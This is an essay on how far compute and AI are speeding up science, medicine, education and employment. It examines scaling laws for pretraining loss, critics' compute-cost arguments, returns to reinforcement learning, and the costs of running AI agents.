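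Checking has therefore become the scarce resource, and AI can do only some of it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about formalisation but warn that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage. The Fermat proof illustrates their concern, since a library full of duplicates and special cases would be hard to build on. Axiom tried to avoid this problem when formalising the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. In *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, it describes the result as a single library that people and agents can reuse.

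### Laboratory science

Most sciences test hypotheses by experiment, and AI produces hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

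The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 study, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it had made them faster. Even if the figure is right, saving seven hours out of 40 lets someone do at most 21 per cent more work.

The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable, since people can see a list of untested ideas getting longer. They are also what one would expect from a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

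overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose reading, analysis and writing take up 40 per cent of a project and experiments the rest. Making the first part ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.6. Making it infinitely fast raises this only to 1.7.

One solution is to automate the experiments as well. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous lowest cost.

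That is a real experimental result, but the problem suited the method unusually well because the robots could test thousands of mixtures at once and each test gave a clear number to improve. A search like this also needs only a few good mixtures out of 36,000, so its success is weak evidence of how often a single suggestion from the model would work. Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch is hard to interpret for the same reason, since three successes would be very impressive in three attempts but not in 300.

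High scores on written biology questions also may not translate into practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models were from mid-2025.

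### Medicine and the "compressed century"

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. The prediction relies on AI's ability to reason and design experiments, which has improved a great deal since then. But by Amdahl's law, the tenfold speed-up he predicts is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up now take less than a tenth of the total time. If trials and approval take six of the ten years needed for a new drug, removing all the other work would make the process only about 1.7 times as fast.

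Amodei discusses this limit and answers, in part, that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller and quicker trial, as the Covid vaccines did. Laboratories can also work on many more drugs at once, which increases the number of cures without making any single one arrive sooner. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on AI finding much better drugs, and it will take trials to establish whether it has.

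A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, MASAI, shows how long that can take. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI. The AI was a specialised program, not a frontier model. Women began to enrol in April 2021, but the main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors found between one screening and the next, so the researchers had to wait two years after each scan. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that screening with AI was no worse. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

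General-purpose models have had fewer trials of this kind. One of the largest studies tested a tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions and warn them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of them and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

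Patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they said they felt better afterwards. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so only a very large study could detect a benefit. OpenAI also helped run this study. But it measured what happened with real patients, which is much better evidence than a model's score on medical exam questions.

These studies always lag behind the latest models. GPT-4o was already old when the results came out, and a five-year trial of a 2026 model would not have results until 2031. Newer models would probably do better, but a hospital can't know by how much without another trial.

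### Education

How students use AI in school matters a great deal. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a second used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third had only their books.

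Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students who had no AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as the students who had no AI.

The chatbot helped students finish exercises but hindered their learning. A stronger model would give more correct answers, but that wouldn't necessarily help, because the students had copied answers instead of working them out. The experiment covered only a few sessions on one subject. Schools would need to follow students for years to find out whether AI tutors improve their education, and more compute won't shorten that step either.

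### Employment

Amodei also made the best-known prediction about jobs, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. The evidence from 2026 fits a much milder version of that prediction.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The title of their August 2026 paper, which begins *No Widespread Displacement*, indicates that they don't see a general loss of jobs. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment.

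The two findings are more compatible than they might seem. Everyone in the 22-to-25 group ages out of it within four years. If employers hire about a fifth fewer young people and dismiss nobody, a gap of around 19 per cent will appear within a few years, while total employment hardly changes.

Whether AI caused the fall in hiring is less certain. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy explains at least part of the decline. The Stanford comparison partly accounts for this, because a general downturn should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. But many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic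 and then cut back for reasons unrelated to AI.

Amodei's prediction depends on AI being able to do whole jobs, and measured abilities fall short of that. Models come close to professionals on well-specified office tasks, but none met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task taken from Epoch's own work. Employers could still hire fewer juniors long before AI can replace one completely, if a senior employee using AI can do the simpler parts of several junior jobs.

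In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against a sudden collapse. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology is much use to them. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, since they had to change their layouts and retrain their workers. More compute would produce a more capable model, but hospitals and insurance companies wouldn't rewrite their procedures any sooner.

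The comparison with electricity may be too reassuring, because people can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything, and more than a billion already use one. Amodei's five-year period ends in 2030, but updates to the Stanford figures should show well before then whether the gap is spreading to older workers.

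## How much training compute a lower error rate needs

More compute makes a model better at predicting text, but each further improvement needs far more compute than the last. Several critics have used this to make calculations in which further progress looks impractical. Their arithmetic is correct, but it is disputed whether error in predicting text is the error that matters.

### The scaling law

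That error is the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives each possible next word a probability. The loss on "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of that word's probability, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 and 90 per cent gives 0.11. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over a large text.

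Some of this loss can never go away. Nobody can know for certain which name follows "My sister is called", so even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero. A scaling law therefore usually has two parts:

loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which comes from the text itself. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as training compute C grows. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks.

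Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the first famous fits in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They left out the irreducible part and found an exponent of only 0.05 for compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that included it, which *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) calls possibly the most influential measurement of its kind:

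loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is called the "Chinchilla" law, after the model that the DeepMind team trained to test it. It largely replaced Kaplan's version and led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, according to *Fluid Intelligence* (2025).

Both a and b are roughly one third. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the best use of 64 times the compute is to make the model and the data each eight times larger. That halves both terms, because the cube root of eight is two. The reducible loss therefore falls as compute to the power of −1/6.

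The cost of any improvement follows from the exponent:

increase in compute = (factor by which the reducible loss falls)^(1/α)

| Exponent α | Cutting the reducible loss by 10% | Halving it | Cutting it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 times the compute | about 1 million times | 10^20 times |
| 0.1 | 3 times | about 1,000 times | 10^10 times |
| 1/6 | 2 times | 64 times | 1 million times |

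The critics mostly use the first two rows. However, Kaplan's 0.05 applies to the whole loss, because his formula had no irreducible part, while the 1/6 applies only to the reducible part, which training can remove. If a model has a loss of 2.0 and the irreducible loss is 1.7, halving the reducible part lowers the total by only 7.5 per cent.

### The $100 billion photo classifier

Critics made this kind of calculation before chatbots were popular. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argues that deep learning needs a lot of computation by design, because a flexible model has to discover which features of the data matter. The paper simulated a problem with 1,000 candidate factors, of which only ten had any effect. A model given only those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model needed 1,500 to reach the same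 accuracy, or 175 with a standard technique that discourages it from using irrelevant factors.

They argued that, in theory, the compute for such models should grow at least as the fourth power of performance. They then collected 1,058 papers and found that it grew faster than that in practice. On ImageNet, a test of recognising what a photograph shows, compute grew as about the ninth power of performance, which is the same as an α of 0.11.

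The best ImageNet system of the time had an error rate of 11.5 per cent and cost about $1 million to train. If the trends continued, reducing the error to 5 per cent would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion.

That figure depends heavily on which curve is used. A factor of 100,000 corresponds to the 14th power, which Thompson and colleagues estimated from data on hardware use. With the ninth power, which they estimated by counting operations, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the compute. An exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well as the power law and implied a cost of 10^19 dollars.

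Progress on ImageNet has taken less compute than the trend implied. In 2022 Google's CoCa model reached an error rate of 9.0 per cent. Judging by the number of chips, their peak speed and the training time, it used about four times the compute of the 2020 record holder. A ninth-power relationship would have required nine times the compute, and a 14th-power one about 31 times. One model is weak evidence against a trend, but the trend should have held for this kind of improvement.

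Some of the other targets made little sense. For English-to-French translation, the "error rate" was 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. A good human translator often chooses different words, so even perfect translations would not get the error down to 10 per cent. Reaching that target was projected to cost $10^35, but nobody needs translations that match the reference so closely.

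The projected compute for the 5 per cent error target on ImageNet is about 10^28 FLOP. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than a hundredth of that. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay the projected costs. Their conclusion that progress would require much more efficient methods has held up far better than the cost projections.

### The "wall" of 2025

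Coveney and Succi applied the argument to chatbots in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025). They work in scientific computing, where researchers judge a method by how fast its error falls as they add compute. Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on random sampling, needs 100 times the compute to reduce the error to a tenth, and scientists already consider that slow. For language models, Coveney and Succi took a "generous" α of 0.1, at which the same reduction takes ten billion times the compute. With the 0.05 that Kaplan found for compute, it takes 10^20 times. They concluded that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

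The calculation treats a language model's loss as if it were a simulation's error, which Coveney and Succi admit is "not entirely correct". A perfect simulation would have no error, but even a perfect language model would have some loss, because ordinary text contains details, such as the name of a stranger's sister, that can't be predicted from the preceding words. If this irreducible loss is more than a tenth of the present loss, no amount of compute can reduce the loss tenfold. That limit comes from the unpredictability of text, so it is only weak evidence about whether a model can do reliable science.

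Other researchers raised a related objection, that the exponents look small only because the fits ignore the irreducible loss. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that this makes no practical difference. If the irreducible part is a share p of the loss at the smallest size, it starts to dominate when the data set has grown by this factor:

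critical growth = ((1 − p) / p)^3

If p is 10 per cent, that factor is only 729. Real training sets are far beyond this point, so the total loss falls slowly even if the true exponent is one third.

Succi and colleagues are right about the total loss, but a slow fall near the irreducible loss can be a sign of success. For example, if the irreducible loss is 1, a model with a total loss of 2 has an avoidable loss of 1. If the avoidable part falls with an exponent of one third, training on 1,000 times the data reduces it to 0.1 and the total to 1.1. A simple power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of 0.09, well inside the range that Succi and colleagues call unsustainable, even though the model had removed 90 per cent of its avoidable loss.

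To explain why the exponents are small, Succi and colleagues cite a theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in which α is about 4 / d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. α falls as d rises because halving the spacing between data points takes twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a flat surface and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Succi and colleagues put d at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. If the theory is right, lowering the error rate by making the same kind of model larger will always take steep increases in compute. To avoid this, researchers would have to change what the model learns from or how it learns, and Succi and colleagues favour models with built-in knowledge of physics.

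### Ord's paradox

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents, argues this more carefully in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He says the straight lines in Kaplan's charts are misleading because both axes are logarithmic. On the compute chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows faster than the third power.

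Halving the loss can more than double the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, though, because loss is a logarithm. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3, for example, raises the typical probability from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent, which is 20 times higher.

Ord also points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most fields, he says, people would be disappointed if they had to multiply their spending by 70 to get a noticeable improvement. He thinks better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the compute needed at every level without changing the exponent.

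Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling must fail, whereas Ord concludes that progress has been impressive over time but poor for the resources used. Companies had a lot of room to spend more, and a slightly better model can be worth far more money. If a model's value grows faster than its cost, scaling can be profitable even with terrible returns in loss. By Kaplan's formula, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19 per cent, yet the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was obvious to anyone who used both. So even a good estimate of the compute needed to lower the loss doesn't show how much a given reduction is worth.

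### What the companies' own curves show

Outsiders could only guess how much training compute a lower error rate needs until OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses in late 2026. The first publication was *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist. It proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress that could inform common safety limits. Its data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on some of its own code that it had kept out of training.

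GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which is 23 per cent lower than GPT-3.5's. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for that model.

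Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

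| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The Claude losses are much lower than the GPT losses because each company tests on its own code. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

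The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points. Most of that gain must have come from later training, especially the reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

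The loss still matters. GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, most likely because its loss was lower, since neither model had o3's training in reasoning. Each company's best model in the table also has that company's lowest loss. An unreleased Claude model from November reached a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2.

The timing also shows that loss and capability are only loosely connected. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times the earlier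 rate of 0.022 a year. But according to 机器之心, METR's analysis also found that capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

Part of this pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covers more text, it is harder to predict, and a curve that isn't corrected for this would understate the progress between those two models. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's loss also fell much faster in 2026, on different data, which makes an artefact less likely.

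If the pattern is real, the slowdown in the flat years was temporary. Extending OpenAI's 2022–2025 trend would have predicted a fall of about 0.02 in 2026, but the actual fall was several times larger. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that an apparent wall applies only to a particular task, resource and range of budgets. Over a short period, a temporary shortage of good data can look the same as a permanent limit. If longer training restores the earlier slope, the limit was probably temporary.

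### How a tiny fall in loss can matter

The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a solution to a problem is 1,000 tokens long and only 20 of them are real decisions, such as which theorem to use. If the model gives each correct decision a probability of 50 per cent, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. If that probability rises to 90 per cent, it gets all 20 right 12 per cent of the time. That change lowers the average loss over the 1,000 tokens by only 0.012, the same as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's unreleased November model.

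The same arithmetic makes long tasks sensitive to small gains in accuracy per step. But the drop in loss that accompanies such a gain can also come from predicting punctuation slightly better, which doesn't help the model solve more problems. Kaplan points out that a developer could also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing the end of pretraining.

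This is why nobody can predict a model's capabilities from the curve. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, so at this year's rate the next one would reach that range in about three to four months.

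Critics have also cited the gap between loss and capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that the measures which had improved with scale did not capture what mattered, and he repeats the point in Fortune (2025). But if the loss is a poor measure of capability, it is also a poor basis for calculating that better capability will require 10^20 times as much compute.

### When the text runs out

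Under the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of text D can't get its loss below E + B / D^b, so lower loss eventually requires more data as well as more compute.

Epoch AI researchers led by Pablo Villalobos estimated in 2024 that the public stock of usable human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The earlier example model, with 200 billion active parameters, used 30 trillion of them. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the compute and use up the whole stock.

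Under the Chinchilla exponents, halving the reducible loss from that starting point is just about possible, and takes 64 times the compute and 240 trillion tokens. Halving it again would take almost 2,000 trillion tokens. If α is 0.1, even the first halving needs about 1,000 times the compute and more text than the central estimate of what is available. The limited supply of text is therefore a stronger argument for the critics' view than the price of compute.

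Developers can get more out of the stock of text by training on it more than once. Scaling laws usually describe a single pass through the data, but Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes worked almost as well as new text, with less benefit from further passes. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be worth roughly 1,200 trillion tokens, enough for another 16-fold increase in compute at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

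Synthetic data, which models write themselves, could add much more training data, though a model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to lose the rare cases. Coveney and Succi see this as a sign of a coming "information catastrophe". But if a developer filters the output with an outside check, keeping only proofs that Lean accepts and programs that pass their tests, each one adds something the model could not reliably produce before. This works best in mathematics and programming, and much less well for history or medical judgement. It also uses compute, because models must generate many attempts that the check rejects.

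Video is a poor replacement for books, although there is a lot of it. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours every minute, or about 260 million hours a year. At Gemini 2.5's default rate of 290 tokens per second of picture and sound, one year of uploads comes to about 270 trillion tokens, nearly the whole stock of text. But most of those tokens describe walls, faces and backgrounds that hardly change from one second to the next. Even if all of this video were continuous speech, the transcripts would come to only about 3 trillion tokens. Video may still teach a model a lot about how objects move, which robots need.

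### Which claim survives

The critics are right that lowering loss takes steeply more compute if a developer keeps the same method and only trains a bigger model on more text. GPT-4.5 is their best example. Coveney and Succi note that it cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and brought no substantial gain in mathematics and science. OpenAI got more from teaching o3 to reason than from making GPT-4.5 larger, so it had a good reason to change its method. The supply of human text also sets a limit, which developers would reach after increasing compute perhaps another 100 to 1,000 times.

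The claim that reliable science is out of reach has proved wrong. Within sixteen months of Coveney and Succi's paper, Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had verified the proof. This did not require cutting a model's loss to a tenth, because Lean caught the mistakes. Where no such check exists, models still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. The critics' worry about reliability remains reasonable there, but their scaling exponents don't show how long that will be true.

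The published curves can't be used to determine α either, because they plot loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Neither company has published one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sudden fall in 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

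## Compute for reinforcement learning and for running agents

OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, mostly because of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and needs additional compute, as does every run of the finished model. Both need more compute as tasks get longer.

### One bit for hours of work

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, because the text already contains the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish an attempt before a grader can score it. If the grade is only pass or fail, even an attempt that takes hours yields at most one bit of information.

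Toby Ord compares pretraining with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Early in pretraining, a model can learn at most 16 bits from a token of text. Once it can predict most of the text, it can learn only a few bits from each new token.

Take the earlier example of a model with 200 billion active parameters, and suppose that one attempt at a long task runs to 200,000 tokens. Generating them takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from them takes another 6:

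compute for one attempt = 8 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5) = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The same compute would cover pretraining on about 267,000 tokens. At three bits per token, the model could learn up to 800,000 bits from them, compared with one bit from the attempt.

An attempt yields one bit of information only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, each attempt yields 0.08 bits on average. GRPO, a widely used training method, scores several attempts at the same task against one another, so the model learns nothing from a task when all the attempts fail. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 per cent, that happens 92 per cent of the time. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to keep replacing those tasks as the model improves.

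The ratio of 800,000 to one understates the value of reinforcement learning, because some bits are more useful than others. Many of the bits from late in pretraining concern names and turns of phrase, while the one bit from a repair job concerns whether the repair worked. Graders can also give partial credit, so a task with 27 checkpoints, about the average in OSWorld 2.0, can provide up to 27 bits, which still leaves a ratio of about 30,000 to one.

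Long attempts also take time that adding more chips can't reduce. If each attempt lasts three hours, a month allows only 240 consecutive rounds of attempts and updates. Asynchronous methods partly avoid this limit by updating the model while slower attempts are still running, so the model learns partly from attempts made by slightly older versions of itself.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

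*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's benchmark charts that a performance gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

In the online version, *How well does RL scale*, Ord notes that o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times the reinforcement learning. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, the AIME score rose from about 26 to 88 per cent with 10,000 times the compute. Both gains are roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase, but two charts of one kind of test are weak evidence that this rate holds generally.

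OpenAI could afford such increases because it started from very little. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to the start | Share of training compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 101 |

The first 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles total training compute. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by 50 and, by Ord's estimate, yields half as much improvement as the first increase.

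The most careful experiments come from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing training methods, and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R is the score before this training and A is the score's ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. When B is 1, a run that uses ten times M achieves 91 per cent of the possible gain, so a longer run can add at most the remaining 9 per cent.

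The middle of such a curve looks like Ord's straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If scores can range from 0 to 100, his 10,000-fold increase in compute to go from 20 to 80 implies a B of about 0.3. With a B of 1, the same gain would take only 16 times the compute.

A developer can fit the formula to a short run and use it to forecast a long one. Khatri and colleagues did this for a model with 8 billion parameters, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the forecast. They raised the ceiling by using a larger mixture-of-experts model, which surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, but slowed learning at first.

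The experiments support Ord's claim that reinforcement learning has diminishing returns for a given model, but not the idea that a given improvement always takes the same amount of compute. A better starting model needs less. The experiments were modest in scale, since 100,000 hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent of peak speed would come to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of the example model's pretraining compute. A forecast that works at that scale may not work for frontier models on tasks that last hours.

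### The slowdown that some expected in 2026

Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, half a year after progress on Epoch's own index accelerated. Both changes roughly coincide with the shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If that shift caused the acceleration, it could also end it.

A developer can easily multiply its reinforcement-learning compute by ten every five months while reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the training budget. Once it takes half, its compute can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If the budget grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If ability also rises with the logarithm of compute, gains from reinforcement learning then come a quarter as fast as before. Early in 2026, forecasters used this reasoning to predict that horizons would go back to doubling every seven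 months by the end of the year.

They hadn't slowed by November, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

One possible explanation is that developers found something else to scale. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the model's jump in ability came from its larger size and that progress might slow again afterwards. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall about seven times as fast in February. So the forecasts were wrong about overall progress in 2026 but may have been right about reinforcement learning. Testing that would require developers to publish how much of their training compute they use for reinforcement learning.

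### What an agent run costs

A model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the scaffold normally sends it the whole history again. If a run starts with s tokens of instructions and each of its n steps adds a tokens, the model reads:

tokens read = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the cost by storing the results of processing the earlier text (caching) and charging much less to reuse them.

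Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. This example assumes Anthropic's usual ratios, with new input at a fifth of the output price, or $8, and cached input at a tenth of the new input price, or $0.80. Each run starts with 10,000 tokens. Each step adds 1,000, of which the model writes 400 and the tools return 600.

| Run | Tokens read | Bill without caching | Bill with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
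| 200 steps | 21.9 million | $178 | $22 |
| 400 steps | 83.8 million | $677 | $76 |
| Four separate attempts of 200 steps | 87.6 million | $714 | $89 |

In the 200-step run, the model's output costs only $3.20, and most of the bill is for rereading the history. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 3.4, even with caching. A scaffold that repeatedly summarised the history to keep the context at an average of 50,000 tokens would cut the 400-step bill to about $25, but the summaries might omit a detail that matters later.

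Running attempts in parallel multiplies the compute used by the number of attempts. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, four independent attempts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success, but picking out the successful one requires a reliable check. Extra attempts also help much less when the model fails the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's two-hour tasks.

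### Paying once or paying every time

A developer can improve a model's answers by paying once for more training or by paying for more inference on every use. Ord estimates that using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning improves performance as much as using ten times as much for inference.

If the example model's reinforcement learning took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of its pretraining, increasing it a hundredfold would add about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. An agent run of 20 million tokens takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so if the extra training replaces a tenfold increase in compute per run, it saves 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP each time. The total saving matches the extra training compute after about five million runs. A company with millions of users might well choose the extra training, but a mathematician who wants one proof would use far less compute with a longer run.

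Charts of score against spending often obscure this choice, because the spending axis is logarithmic. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent at $1 per question, 50 per cent at $10 and 80 per cent at $100, the hundredfold increase Ord describes. Progress looks steady on such a chart because the points form a straight line, but the first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 per question and the second an extra $90. If the gains come from reinforcement learning instead, the first requires an additional 99 times the original compute and the second a further 9,900 times.

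Ord worries that most further gains will come from longer reasoning, which every user will pay for on every request. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises a reply by Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain, who found that the cost of reaching a given score falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 100 times too much today would be affordable in two to three years. This is a good answer to Ord's worry for users who can wait, but the newest abilities will still be expensive when they first appear.

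### Agents against wages

Completing a task with an AI agent can cost more or less than paying a person to do it. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, which costs $80 at $50 an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $350 per completed task, more than four times as much, while Simular's agent cost $56. The AI bill for GitHub's rewrite was about $120,000. One to two years of work by the team it replaced would have cost $1 million to $2 million, if that team had five engineers at $200,000 a year each.

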